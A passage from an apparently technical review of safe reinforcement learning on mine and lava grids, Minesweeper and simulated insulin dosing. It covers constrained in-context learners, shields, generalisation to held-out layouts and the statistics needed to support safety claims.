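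Knowledge about fatal mines has to come from sensors, from the designer, or from the failures of earlier agents. The source matters a great deal in Lava, a task from the experiments by Six and colleagues. A wall of lava with one gap divides a 10 × 10 room, and the agent sees only a 3 × 3 patch of the room. Stepping on lava ends the episode with no reward.

The Pinductor method has a language model write a small program that describes how the world works. It tests the program by running the belief update on recorded episodes, has the language model repair what fits badly, and then plans with the result. After three practice episodes, the agent reached the goal in 83% of runs. DreamerV3, a well-known method that learns a model of the world from experience, never reached the goal after 1,000 episodes from scratch. It reached it in 39% of runs when its memory started with the same recordings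 that Pinductor had.

Those recordings deliberately included failures, because successful episodes may never show what happens when an agent walks into lava. Pinductor also had a written description of the task that used the word "lava". Without any description, its reward on this task fell to the level of DreamerV3 trained from scratch. The 83% therefore measures how well the agent used knowledge it was given, with very little learned by trial and error.

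### SafeDarkRoom: mines the agent survives

Moeini and colleagues get around the problem by making the mines survivable. In SafeDarkRoom, the agent starts at the centre of a 9 × 9 grid with 25 obstacles. It senses only its own position, so it cannot see the goal or the obstacles. Reaching the goal earns one point and ends the episode. Each step onto an obstacle adds 1 to the cost but does not end the episode. An episode lasts at most 30 steps, and the agent gets 50 episodes on each layout.

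The agent's network is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Its weights stay frozen during the test. Its input is the record of past positions, moves, rewards and costs, which holds up to 1,500 steps, or 50 episodes of 30 steps each. It also receives the remaining budget, which starts at the limit δ and falls by one each time the agent hits a mine.

The training method is called SCARED. It uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, like several of the planners with a known map, but has to apply the budget to every episode separately. A separate multiplier for each of the 50 episodes would fix the number of episodes in advance and, according to Moeini and colleagues, makes training unstable. SCARED therefore uses one multiplier for all of them and maximises

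$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k} G(\tau_k)\Big] - \lambda \sum_{k}\big[\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_c(\tau_k)] - \delta\big]_+ ,$$

where [*x*]₊ is *x* if positive and zero otherwise. Take a budget of 2 and three episodes with average costs of 5, 2 and 0. A plain sum of the differences would be 3 + 0 − 2 = 1, so the harmless third episode would pay for most of the damage in the first. SCARED counts the full excess of 3. It then adjusts λ by the same update rule as other Lagrangian methods, applied to the episode with the highest average cost.

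Moeini and colleagues prove that if this procedure converges, the resulting policy solves the original problem, but they don't prove that it converges. Their code differs slightly from this rule because it uses the cost of the worst episode played instead of an average. An agent whose average cost is exactly on budget will often go over in at least one of 50 episodes, so the code pushes the agent to be more cautious than the stated problem requires.

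On the test layouts, the SCARED agent's return rose and its cost fell over successive episodes. Moeini and colleagues show this in curves and give few numbers. They also varied the budget from 1 to 10, and the agent took more risk and got a higher return when the budget was larger. Nearly all episodes stayed within budget. The looser budgets aren't much of a test, though, because obstacles cover 31% of the grid, so an agent that wandered evenly over it for all 30 steps would hit only about nine.

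The closest competing method was a transformer trained to imitate the learning histories of a standard constrained learner. It showed a similar pattern but adapted more slowly, although it used about four times as many training steps and a network about four times as large. Two other methods, which update their weights on the test layout but keep no record across episodes, failed to learn safe behaviour.

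SCARED performed poorly when Moeini and colleagues cut the memory from 1,500 steps to 150, enough for five full episodes. This is the best evidence that the agent uses its record of past hits.

### Are the edge layouts harder or only different?

Moeini and colleagues wanted a test that an agent couldn't pass by interpolation. If the training goals occupy the black squares of a chessboard and the test goals the white ones, every test goal is new but lies between familiar ones. SafeDarkRoom instead places goals and obstacles mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edge in tests. With *d* the distance of a cell from the centre, its chance of being chosen is proportional to

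$$e^{-0.5\,d} \ \text{ in training} \qquad \text{and} \qquad e^{+0.5\,d} \ \text{ in tests.}$$

This changes how hard and how familiar the task is. The estimates below assume that the generator draws 25 different obstacle cells with these weights and that the agent moves in four directions.

| | Training layouts | Test layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from start to goal | 3.4 moves | 5.5 moves |
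| Goal within four moves of the start | 73% | 28% |
| Chance that a given neighbour of the start is an obstacle | about 68% | about 9% |
| Obstacles on an average direct route to the goal | about 1.3 | about 0.9 |

The goal is harder to find in the tests than in training, because it is farther away and there are more cells to search, but reaching it is less dangerous. In roughly a fifth of training layouts, obstacles fill all four cells around the start, so the agent can't leave without hitting one. This almost never happens in the tests, where a direct route also crosses fewer obstacles despite being longer.

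A low cost on the test layouts is therefore partly due to the layouts themselves, and a low return there could come from the longer search rather than poor adaptation. To separate the effects of layout and adaptation, an experimenter could compare the agent's results with those of a second agent trained on edge layouts, or move the obstacles while leaving the goals in place.

The size of the shift is also slightly uncertain. The main text defines *d* as the straight-line distance, but the proof in the appendix uses the square of that distance. With squared distances, about 94% of test goals would be in one of the four corners, eight moves from the start, and the test would be much more extreme than the table suggests.

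### A shield on top of SCARED

A SCARED agent knows its remaining budget, but nothing checks its moves against it. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add such a check. Four networks estimate the future cost of each possible move, and the shield takes the highest of the four estimates, *Q*⁺, to guard against optimism. If *B* is the remaining budget and π(*a*) the probability that the SCARED policy gives to move *a*, the shield gives that move the weight

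$$w(a) = \pi(a)\,\exp\!\big(-[\,Q^+(a) - B\,]_+\big)$$

and then rescales the weights into probabilities. A move that fits the budget keeps its full weight, and one that would overspend by a single unit keeps 37% of it.

Suppose the remaining budget is 1 and the policy gives equal weight to four moves, with predicted costs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. The shielded agent chooses them with probabilities of 41%, 41%, 15% and 2%, so about one time in six it picks a move whose predicted cost exceeds the budget. A stricter version, which blocks such moves whenever an alternative exists, hit slightly fewer mines in SafeDarkRoom but had a slightly lower return. In practice the shield is more lenient than the formula, because on this grid it multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 before comparing it with the predicted costs.

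Kwon and colleagues compared the two agents on 100 edge layouts, with budgets between 1 and 15. The only reward is one point for reaching the goal, so an agent's average return is the share of episodes in which it reached the goal.

| | SCARED alone | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that reached the goal | 62% | 90% |
| Hits per episode | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Hits per layout, over 50 episodes | 83 | about 44 |

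The last row, which follows from the one above it, shows how much this kind of learning depends on surviving hits. Even the better agent takes about 44 hits on a layout with 25 obstacles, so on average at least 18 are on obstacles it has hit before. These repeats may not be mistakes, because an agent with an average budget of eight hits per episode has little reason to walk around an obstacle it knows about. But the figures can't show how either agent would do if a hit were fatal. Judging that would require the share of episodes with no hits.

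The agents differ most when the budget is tight. With a budget of about 1, the shielded agent reached the goal in more than 40 of its 50 episodes while staying within the budget. SCARED alone reached it in fewer than ten, and kept its cost down by mostly not getting there. The training layouts may have encouraged this, since leaving the start in those layouts usually meant a high risk of hitting a mine.

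The shielded agent exceeded its budget when the budget was close to zero. Kwon and colleagues explain that with so little allowance, a small error in the estimates is enough to cause a violation. This is the most worrying place to fail for safety, because a hit would probably be a disaster for an owner who sets a budget near zero.

Kwon and colleagues also use a looser constraint than the SCARED paper. They require only that the average number of hits per episode on a layout stay within the budget, not that every episode does. With a budget of 1 and 50 episodes, an agent could take ten hits in each of the first five episodes and none in the rest, and still comply. The agent knows least about the mines in those first episodes, so the looser constraint permits the extra hits that result from hiding them.

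The theory behind the shield is limited too. Kwon and colleagues prove that if a move leaves some budget to spare, the next state will also have budget to spare, up to errors in the cost estimate and in the learned model of the grid. They state that this doesn't guarantee that the whole run is safe. On SafeDarkRoom, the cost estimates passed a related consistency check on only 72% of moves, so the error terms aren't negligible.

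It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from checking moves during the test, because the table compares two complete training methods rather than one agent with and without a shield. On grids with few possible moves, the shield is already active while the agent gathers its training data, and the shielded agent trains with objectives that SCARED lacks.

### Minesweeper: fatal mines with clues

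In Minesweeper, opening a single mine loses the game, but every safe cell the player opens shows how many of its eight neighbours hold mines. The player wins by opening all the safe cells. It can open them in any order, so it has to update its belief about where the mines are and accept a series of risks, but it doesn't have to plan a route.

On a 4 × 4 board with two mines, the first click hits a mine with probability 2/16, or 12.5%, so no player can keep its risk of losing below 10% unless the rules protect that click. If the player safely opens a corner and it shows a 1, one of the corner's three neighbours holds a mine, so each has a one in three chance of being mined. The other mine is equally likely to be in any of the remaining 12 cells, so the safest next click is one of those, with an 8.3% chance of hitting a mine.

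Six and colleagues used the version of Minesweeper in POPGym, a set of tasks for agents that see only part of their surroundings. This version tests memory as well as inference, because the agent sees only the count for the cell it has just opened, not the rest of the board. The boards are 4 × 4 with two mines, 6 × 6 with six mines and 8 × 8 with ten mines. The table shows how often several kinds of agent won.

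| Agent | 4 × 4 | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with a correct model of the game | 60% | 3% | 0% |
| Pinductor, with a model written by a language model | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model choosing clicks directly | 67% | 13% | 0% |
| Recurrent network trained for 1,000 games | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model that is shown the mines | 83% | 63% | 30% |

Most of these figures come from 30 games each, so 3% is a single win and the differences on the smallest board mean little. But performance clearly collapses on the larger boards, even for the planner with a perfect model of the rules. That planner represents its belief by 80 sample layouts and examines 30 positions before each click, enough to look one or two clicks ahead. The 4 × 4 board has only 120 possible layouts, so 80 samples can cover many of them. The 6 × 6 board has about 1.9 million layouts and the 8 × 8 board about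 150 billion.

Six and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is inference and planning, and that larger budgets for both would not be enough without better methods. The result reflects the failure of an approximation that works for a belief over a few hundred possibilities, not a limit on how well the game can be played. An ordinary computer can go through all 1.9 million layouts of the 6 × 6 board, discard those that contradict the counts, and calculate the exact chance of a mine in every cell.

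The language model in the last row of the table could see where the mines were and only had to avoid them, yet it lost more than a third of its games on the 6 × 6 board. Its results follow the same formula as the blind walk at the start of this section. Six and colleagues point out that an error rate of about 1.5% per click explains the losses, since 0.985³⁰ is about 0.64. On the largest board, which has 54 safe cells, an error rate of 2% per click leaves about a one in three chance of winning.

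*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also uses Minesweeper, as one of ten groups of text games for training language models to gather information. It has 1,000 boards for training, 200 for testing and a limit of 20 turns per game. The model plays each board many times and is trained to prefer its quickest win over a randomly chosen worse game. The worse game may be a loss or a slower win, so the training favours speed and doesn't treat hitting a mine as a separate kind of harm.

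Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, train a model to use its own failures. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three tries at the same board. After a loss, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, then starts again from the same initial state with the reflection available to it. Training credits early tries with part of the reward from later ones, so a losing first try can still be rewarded if it turns up useful information.

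They tested it on 6 × 6 boards with three mines, using a small language model, Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Won on first try | Won within two | Won within three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 6.6% | 8.6% |
| Best ordinary reinforcement learning | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |

When the first try failed, the LaMer agent won on the second about 40% of the time, and the ordinary agent about 6%. Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary training makes the agent's play much less varied, so a second try tends to look like the first. LaMer's success within three tries rose further, to 80.5%, when its memory held only the written reflections and not the record of earlier clicks. Both agents did worse with more mines, but LaMer still led by about five percentage points at the highest number tested.

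These success rates are not comparable with those of Six and colleagues. LaMer's boards have half as many mines as the 6 × 6 boards in POPGym, the first click is always safe, opening an empty area reveals all of it at once, and the model sees the whole board at every turn. The rates also don't show how well the strongest language models can play, because Qwen3-4B was already a small model when it came out in 2025. Six and colleagues used Qwen 3.6 Plus, released in April 2026, for their Minesweeper games.

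LaMer gets its advantage in the same way as the agents in SafeDarkRoom, by hitting mines and then using what it learns. It loses 56% of its first tries, compared with 48% for the ordinary agent, because its training makes early losses worth risking. That risk makes sense in a game with restarts, but the ordinary agent is safer for a vehicle that gets only one crossing.

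## Does an agent trained on some layouts stay safe on new ones?

An agent that gets only one crossing can't find out where the mines are by hitting them, so it has to rely on what it learned on other layouts. Agents with perfect training records still walk into danger when the layout changes, and how often depends on how many layouts they trained on and how the new ones differ.

### Three claims with one name

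Researchers use the word "generalisation" for three claims that need different tests.

The weakest claim is that the method works on many layouts when a new agent trains on each one, so no agent faces an unfamiliar layout. To test this claim, researchers need to train a separate agent on each of many layouts, using the same settings throughout so that they can't tune the method to one map.

A stronger claim is that a single trained agent works on new layouts from the same generator as its training layouts. To test this, researchers have to set some layouts aside before training, freeze the agent's weights afterwards, and report results only on the held-out layouts.

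The strongest claim is that the agent still works when the layout generator changes, for example when it places mines more densely or in another part of the grid. Testing this requires a second generator and a comparison agent trained on the new layouts to show how much harder they are.

| Claim | Earlier studies that bear on it |
|---|---|
| The method works when it trains or plans afresh on each layout | Geibel and Wysotzki (one grid), RAlph (four mazes), Threshold UCT (192 maps) |
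| One trained agent works on new layouts from the same generator | The naval minefield (new mine positions in every episode), Tajwar and colleagues (1,000 training boards, 200 test boards) |
| One trained agent works when the generator changes | SafeDarkRoom (obstacles move from centre to edge) |

Di Castro and colleagues' 50 layouts could belong in either of the first two rows, because the paper doesn't make clear whether each layout had its own agent.

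Success on one row doesn't carry over to the next. RAlph's table of predictions is useless on any other maze. An agent that can't see FrozenLake's holes could learn that a hole on one side of the start means the other side is frozen, and could rely on this rule on every held-out map from the same generator. On maps generated without the path check, the same step has a 20% chance of ending in a hole.

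### Lava on unfamiliar grids

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) is the main controlled study of held-out layouts. Each layout is a 5 × 5 grid with one lava cell and one goal. The agent earns one point for reaching the goal and loses one for stepping on lava. The episode ends when either happens, or after 50 steps.

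In the Full version, the agent sees the whole grid. In the Reveal version, it sees a 3 × 3 patch around itself and uncovers more of the map as it moves. Kenton and colleagues varied the number of training layouts, trained each agent until it stopped improving on them, and then tested it for one episode on each unseen layout, with no further learning. They count running out of time as an acceptable failure and stepping on lava as a catastrophe, so their results, unlike the success rates on the older minefields, separate catastrophes from other failures.

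The standard agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the long-run value of each move. After training on 1,000 layouts, it still hit lava on new ones. When it failed to reach the goal, it had often hit lava rather than harmlessly run out of time. The paper plots these rates but doesn't give exact numbers.

The 1,000 training layouts were apparently too few for the agent to learn that lava is equally dangerous in every cell. If the agent, lava and goal can occupy any three different cells, there are 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 layouts. A random 1,000 of them put lava in each cell about 40 times, so the agent had almost certainly encountered lava everywhere on the grid, but it had not encountered most combinations of lava, goal and its own position. The network receives the picture as a list of pixel values, and its design does not build in the fact that lava in one corner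 is as dangerous as lava in another, so it has to learn this from examples.

Agents saw the whole map in Full but only part of it in Reveal. They reached the goal on more new layouts in Full, but their catastrophe rates were similar in both. Much of the harm in Reveal therefore can't be due to the hidden part of the map.

### An ensemble and a blocker

Kenton and colleagues significantly reduced catastrophes with two simple additions, even with very few training layouts. One was an ensemble of nine DQNs with different random starting weights. The agent averages their estimates for each move and makes the move with the highest average. In one example, a single network's estimate is highest for stepping left into the lava, but the average of all nine is highest for a different move.

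Averaging helps most when the networks make different mistakes. Suppose that each of nine networks has a 10% chance of choosing the lava on an unfamiliar grid, independently of the others. A majority would then choose it on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such grids. But if all nine have learned the same mistake from the same training layouts, voting won't correct it.

The other addition was a blocker, a separate network that estimates how likely a move is to lead straight into lava. It learns from every move the agent made in training, each labelled by whether a catastrophe followed. At test time, if the blocker's estimate for the agent's preferred move is above a threshold, the blocker checks the agent's next-best move instead. If every move is above the threshold, the episode ends.

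After training on more than 100 layouts, the agent with a blocker reached the goal less often than the plain DQN. Kenton and colleagues suspect the blocker raises too many false alarms. They still consider avoiding catastrophes much more important than solving most layouts.

A blocker of this kind doesn't enforce a risk budget when the agent can slip. On the 7 × 5 grid from the beginning, each move on the straight route has at most a 0.1 chance of ending on a mine. A perfectly accurate blocker with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore allow every move, even though the whole route carries a risk of 0.2.

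### When the harm comes later

The second test in the same paper uses CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels in which the agent runs and jumps from left to right to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues removed every hazard except lava. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, to train five agents on each of four training sets, which contained 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels.

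Combining the five agents by majority vote or by averaging gave about the same catastrophe rate as a single agent, with a slight improvement at 10 levels. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did worse than the plain agent. The CoinRun comparison doesn't include the blocker. It would probably have struggled too, because it only recognises moves that cause immediate harm.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that the delay between mistake and harm explains the difference. On the grid, a wrong move puts the agent on lava immediately. In CoinRun, the agent jumps and falls into the lava several steps later, and it can't save itself in mid-air. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differ in algorithm, ensemble size and image complexity, so they don't isolate the effect of the delay.

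The ensemble did give a useful warning signal. The agent calls for help when

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma$$

crosses a threshold, where μ is the average of the five agents' estimates of how well things will go, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are weights. On 1,000 unseen levels, including the disagreement σ improved predictions of a catastrophe on the next step for agents trained on 10 levels. It helped less for agents trained on more levels, and less for predictions 10 steps ahead.

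A warning one step ahead usually comes too late, because the agent is already in the air and even a human who takes over the controls can't prevent the fall. A warning before the jump would be much more useful, but it is also much harder to give.

### How much variety is enough?

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents on sets of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 grid mazes. The agents had to collect objects with positive rewards and avoid objects with negative ones. In every condition, agents reached the best possible reward on their training mazes. Their rewards on new mazes ranged from poor to very good, rising with the number of training mazes and falling with the difficulty of the task. Agents trained on 10 mazes did badly on new mazes of all three types tested.

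Kenton and colleagues cite this study as showing that perfect generalisation is possible with 10,000 layouts. That number isn't a general minimum, because the study tested no training sets of between 1,000 and 10,000 layouts. It also measured only total reward, so it doesn't give a separate rate of harm. In both studies, results on the training layouts revealed almost nothing about results on new ones.

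In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomly flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes and kept the result fixed for each maze. With a 50% chance of a flip, an object's appearance no longer indicated whether it was good or bad, so the agent could succeed only by memorising individual mazes. On small training sets, agents still came close to the best possible reward.

Random slips don't solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues tried random starting positions and "sticky" actions, where the agent's previous move is sometimes repeated in place of the one it chose. Neither reliably prevented memorisation, and adding them at test time didn't reliably expose it. Slips on a mine grid likewise vary the agent's path but not the positions of the mines.

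More varied training is the obvious remedy. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that agents in simulated control tasks generalised well once their training was diverse enough, although they overfitted more when they had to work from natural images.

### Uncertainty on a fully visible map

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) explain in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that an agent can see every cell and still face uncertainty, because it may not know the consequences of its actions.

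Suppose every mine in a small set of training layouts happens to lie in the top half of the grid. Two rules fit the agent's experience: all red cells are deadly, or only red cells in the top half are. A new layout has a red cell in the bottom half, on the shortest route. The agent sees the cell clearly but can't tell which rule applies. If its training leaves a 20% chance that the cell is deadly, crossing it carries a risk of 0.2, even if the agent never slips.

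In general, the training data *D* leave a probability distribution over the MDPs that the agent might be in. A test episode is then equivalent to drawing one MDP *M* from this distribution without telling the agent which. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP, from the philosophers' word for what concerns knowledge. If the agent starts from a sound prior, the expected return of a policy π on the test is

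$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

The same equation holds for costs because it only takes an average. An agent's expected cost on new layouts stays within budget only if its average cost over all these possibilities does. Constrained training normally checks the average cost only on the training layouts.

Ordinary training can even remove the cautious behaviour that an agent needs in a new layout. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a map at the entrance. After enough practice in a few zoos, the robot reads their maps perfectly, so it stops looking through windows. In a new zoo, it may misread the map more than 5% of the time, in which case looking through the windows would have been more reliable.

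The equivalent on a mine grid is to walk around anything that might be a mine. Training for maximum return discourages this because the agent has learned exactly which cells are harmful in every training layout, so the detours only waste moves there. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy under this kind of uncertainty may have to take actions that are suboptimal in every MDP the agent considers possible.

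They also propose that the agent learn from its mistakes within the episode. In a second example, the agent guesses what an image shows and loses a point for each wrong guess until it gets it right. Suppose it is 80% sure of one label, only one other label is possible, and the discount factor is 0.9. Always guessing the more likely label loses 10 points when that label is wrong, or 2 points on average, while switching after a wrong guess loses only 0.2 points on average. When mines are fatal, the agent can't try again after a mistake, so it can only use its uncertainty to be careful beforehand.

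Ghosh and colleagues turn the theory into a training method called LEEP. It trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalises each for disagreeing with the combined policy. They tested it on four games from Procgen, a set of video games with generated levels, using 200 training levels per game. LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. When trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO, unlike LEEP, got worse on new levels during training and ended up scoring below the random policy it started from.

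These scores measure return, and LEEP's way of combining policies could be poor at avoiding mines. It gives each move the highest probability that any of the four policies assigns to it, then rescales. If three policies always go right and one always goes left into a mine, the combined agent goes left half the time, whereas a plain average would go left a quarter of the time. The penalty for disagreement makes such splits less likely, but the rule favours exploration, and it did better than averaging on the maze game. A version designed for safety would need to give more weight to the policy that avoids the dangerous move.

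### When the bridge moves

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test in which the training and test layouts differ by design. The agent trains on one layout, where it has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and is then tested on layouts where the bridge is one cell higher or lower.

Agents using two learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, trained for a million steps. On the shifted layouts, their average returns were −72.5 and −78.5, in a task where reaching the goal adds 50 points and each step subtracts one. Some agents ran straight into the lava, while others pushed against the same wall for the whole episode. An agent that uses all 100 steps without reaching the goal scores −100, so the averages don't show how often agents ran into the lava.

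Leike and colleagues deliberately used a single training layout. If an agent trained on many variants, the changes in the test would be familiar, and handling them would require much weaker generalisation. They suggest that an agent could pass by sensing the lava and reacting to it, or by keeping as far from it as possible in case something changes. But an agent can get a perfect score on a single fixed layout by memorising a sequence of moves, so training doesn't require it to learn what lava looks like. The test is therefore a good check on built-in caution, but it can't show how well an agent learns from varied experience.

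The rules of movement can change as well as the map. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) studies robots whose friction or gravity differs from training, and has the agent infer the change from its recent movements. On a mine grid, the equivalent is a change in the slip probability. If it doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 on the 7 × 5 grid, the risk of the detour rises from about 0.06 to more than 0.12. A policy that takes the detour would then exceed a risk limit of 0.1 that it met before, even though the layout is the same.

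Kwon and colleagues, who added a shield to SCARED, tested their method on both held-out tasks from the training range and tasks from a changed generator. For two simulated robots with new target speeds from the training range, the method cut average costs by 74% and 81%, although the robot with the 81% cut also lost 39% of its return. For two other robots, whose goals and obstacles had moved from the centre to the edge, costs were higher than SCARED's in the first episodes and then 20% to 25% lower. The tasks differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference in results to the changed generator.

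### Choosing the training layouts

If an agent can train on only a limited number of layouts, the choice of layouts may matter. A curriculum presents tasks in a chosen order, usually from easy to hard. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) reviews several ways to build one automatically. Some methods replay the levels from which the agent has most to learn. Others have an adversary design levels that are hard but not impossible. Ruling out impossible levels matters on a mine grid, because an adversary trained only to make the agent fail could wall off the goal.

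Koprulu and colleagues point out that a curriculum that ignores cost can make training more dangerous. In their maze, the agent starts in the bottom left corner and must learn to reach goals along the top, with hazards in between. A standard method gradually moves the practice goals closer to the final ones, which puts many of them among the hazards. The agent then learns either to cross the hazards or to stay away from the goals.

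Their own method, safe curriculum generation (SCG), begins with goals that the agent can reach at low cost. It then favours goals with high rewards, and finally approaches the target goals while keeping both cost and reward at acceptable levels. In the maze, this leads the practice goals around the hazards. To measure harm during training, they add up each episode's expected cost above the limit *D*:

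$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{l}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\text{cost in episode } l] - D\,\big]_+ .$$

On the maze and two simulated robot tasks, with a cost limit of zero, SCG was the only one of nine methods to reach both zero final cost and the highest success rate on all three. On each task, it also had the lowest regret among the methods that reached both. Some alternatives caused less harm in training but didn't reliably learn to reach the goals.

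This is good evidence that the order of tasks affects how much harm an agent does while learning, but not that an agent stays safe on new mine layouts, because the hazards stay in place. Only the goal's position and the distance that counts as reaching it vary. The final tests also use the same set of goals that the curriculum was working towards. SCG's lower regret matters mainly for agents that have to practise in the real world.

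*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) varies the constraint instead of the task, starting with a loose one and tightening it during training. This could help on mine grids, where an agent under a strict constraint from the start may learn only to stay put, but it doesn't make the layouts more varied.

### Safe on one patient, unsafe on nine others

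The clearest figures on agents that learn a constraint in one setting and break it in another come from outside grid worlds. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained agents to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. They used eight constrained learning algorithms, three combinations of diabetes type and treatment, and three age groups. They trained each agent on one patient, then tested it on new patients, nine for each type of diabetes.

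They judged the agents by two clinical measures. Time in range is the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index penalises dangerous highs and lows, so lower is better. Their example targets are a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
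|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patient and missed both on the new ones. Their new patients spent 1.5 to 2.1 times as long outside the safe range as the training patient did. The exception, PCPO, did slightly better on new patients, but only because it had never learned to control glucose.

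Kwon and colleagues call this a distribution shift. Of the three claims above, it is closer to the one about held-out cases from the same population, with only one training patient. The maze results suggest that an agent trained on a single case should generalise badly, so the table doesn't show how agents trained on 10 or 100 patients would do. The comparison also lacks agents trained on the test patients, so some of the gap may be because those patients are harder to treat.

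The researchers then added a shield that predicts each patient's glucose over the next two hours and discourages recommendations that would take it too low or too high. Unlike the blocker on the lava grids, this predictor uses recent readings to adjust to the new patient. For patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, the shield raised time in range by 13.5 points to 95.1% for CPO, and by 14.2 points to 93.0% for PPO-Lag. Gains were smaller and less consistent for type 2 patients without a pump. With PPO-Lag, for example, time in range rose by 4.5 points but glucose levels swung more widely.

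The shield's lower threshold is 80 mg/dL, 10 above the clinical limit of 70. A theorem shows that if the predictor overestimates glucose by at most 10 with probability 1 − α, then any recommendation that passes the check keeps glucose above 70 over the prediction period with at least that probability. The condition has to hold for the new patient, so the guarantee depends on how well the predictor generalises, rather than the policy. The guarantee is also incomplete, because the shield only makes failing recommendations less likely, and it switches the predictive check off when glucose is already between 60 and 80 to avoid overreacting to noise.

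The shield also needs a reasonable policy, because it mostly reweights recommendations that are already likely under the policy. With PCPO, patients with type 1 diabetes still spent only 35% of their time in the safe range when the shield was used.

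## How many layouts does a safety claim need?

An agent that never leaves the start stays within every risk limit on every layout, so a violation rate means little without a success rate. Even when a test reports both rates, running thousands of episodes can make the evidence for a safety claim look much stronger than it is.

### Safe or only idle?

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven constrained learning methods on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. PPO-Lag kept its average cost within the limit in 96% of the 24 cases, the most of any method, but it earned the highest reward among methods within the limit in only two. P3O stayed within the limit in just 71% of cases but earned the highest safe reward in eight. A table of violations alone would put PPO-Lag first and leave out its weaker record on reward.

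If hitting a mine doesn't end the episode, the goal rate and the mine-hit rate don't determine how often the agent reaches the goal without hitting a mine. When an agent reaches the goal in 90% of runs and hits a mine in 10%, the share of runs in which it does the first without the second could be anywhere from 80% to 90%, so the experimenter has to count those runs directly. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) reports this share as the safe goal rate and cautions that the best achievable rate depends heavily on the layout. It is zero if hazards block every path. A safe goal rate of 60% could therefore be poor on easy layouts and optimal on hard ones.

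### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of hitting a mine on a new layout. Its chance of getting through *n* independent layouts without a hit is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest *p* that still gives a clean record one time in twenty is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} .$$

If an agent hits no mines on 50 layouts, we can be 95% confident only that it hits mines on fewer than 5.8% of layouts, or about one in 17. For small risks, this upper bound is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of layouts tested.

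The same reasoning works if the agent hits a few mines. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the failure probability at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time. *CORE-RL* (2026) approves a policy for use only if this bound, not just the observed failure rate, is within the acceptable limit. The table shows how many layouts a test needs at 95% confidence.

| Limit on the risk per layout | No hits | One hit | Two hits |
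|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

These bounds are one-sided, which suits a question about a maximum. A two-sided interval has a higher upper limit. For no successes in 50 trials, *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives a range from 0 to 7.1%.

The minimum test is also hard to pass. An agent with a true risk of 0.5%, half the limit, has a 78% chance of hitting at least one mine on 299 layouts. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need a true risk of about 0.035%. A developer who expects a few hits should plan a larger test from the start. Retraining the agent on the layouts where it failed and retesting it on them doesn't count, because those layouts are no longer held out.

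### More episodes or more layouts?

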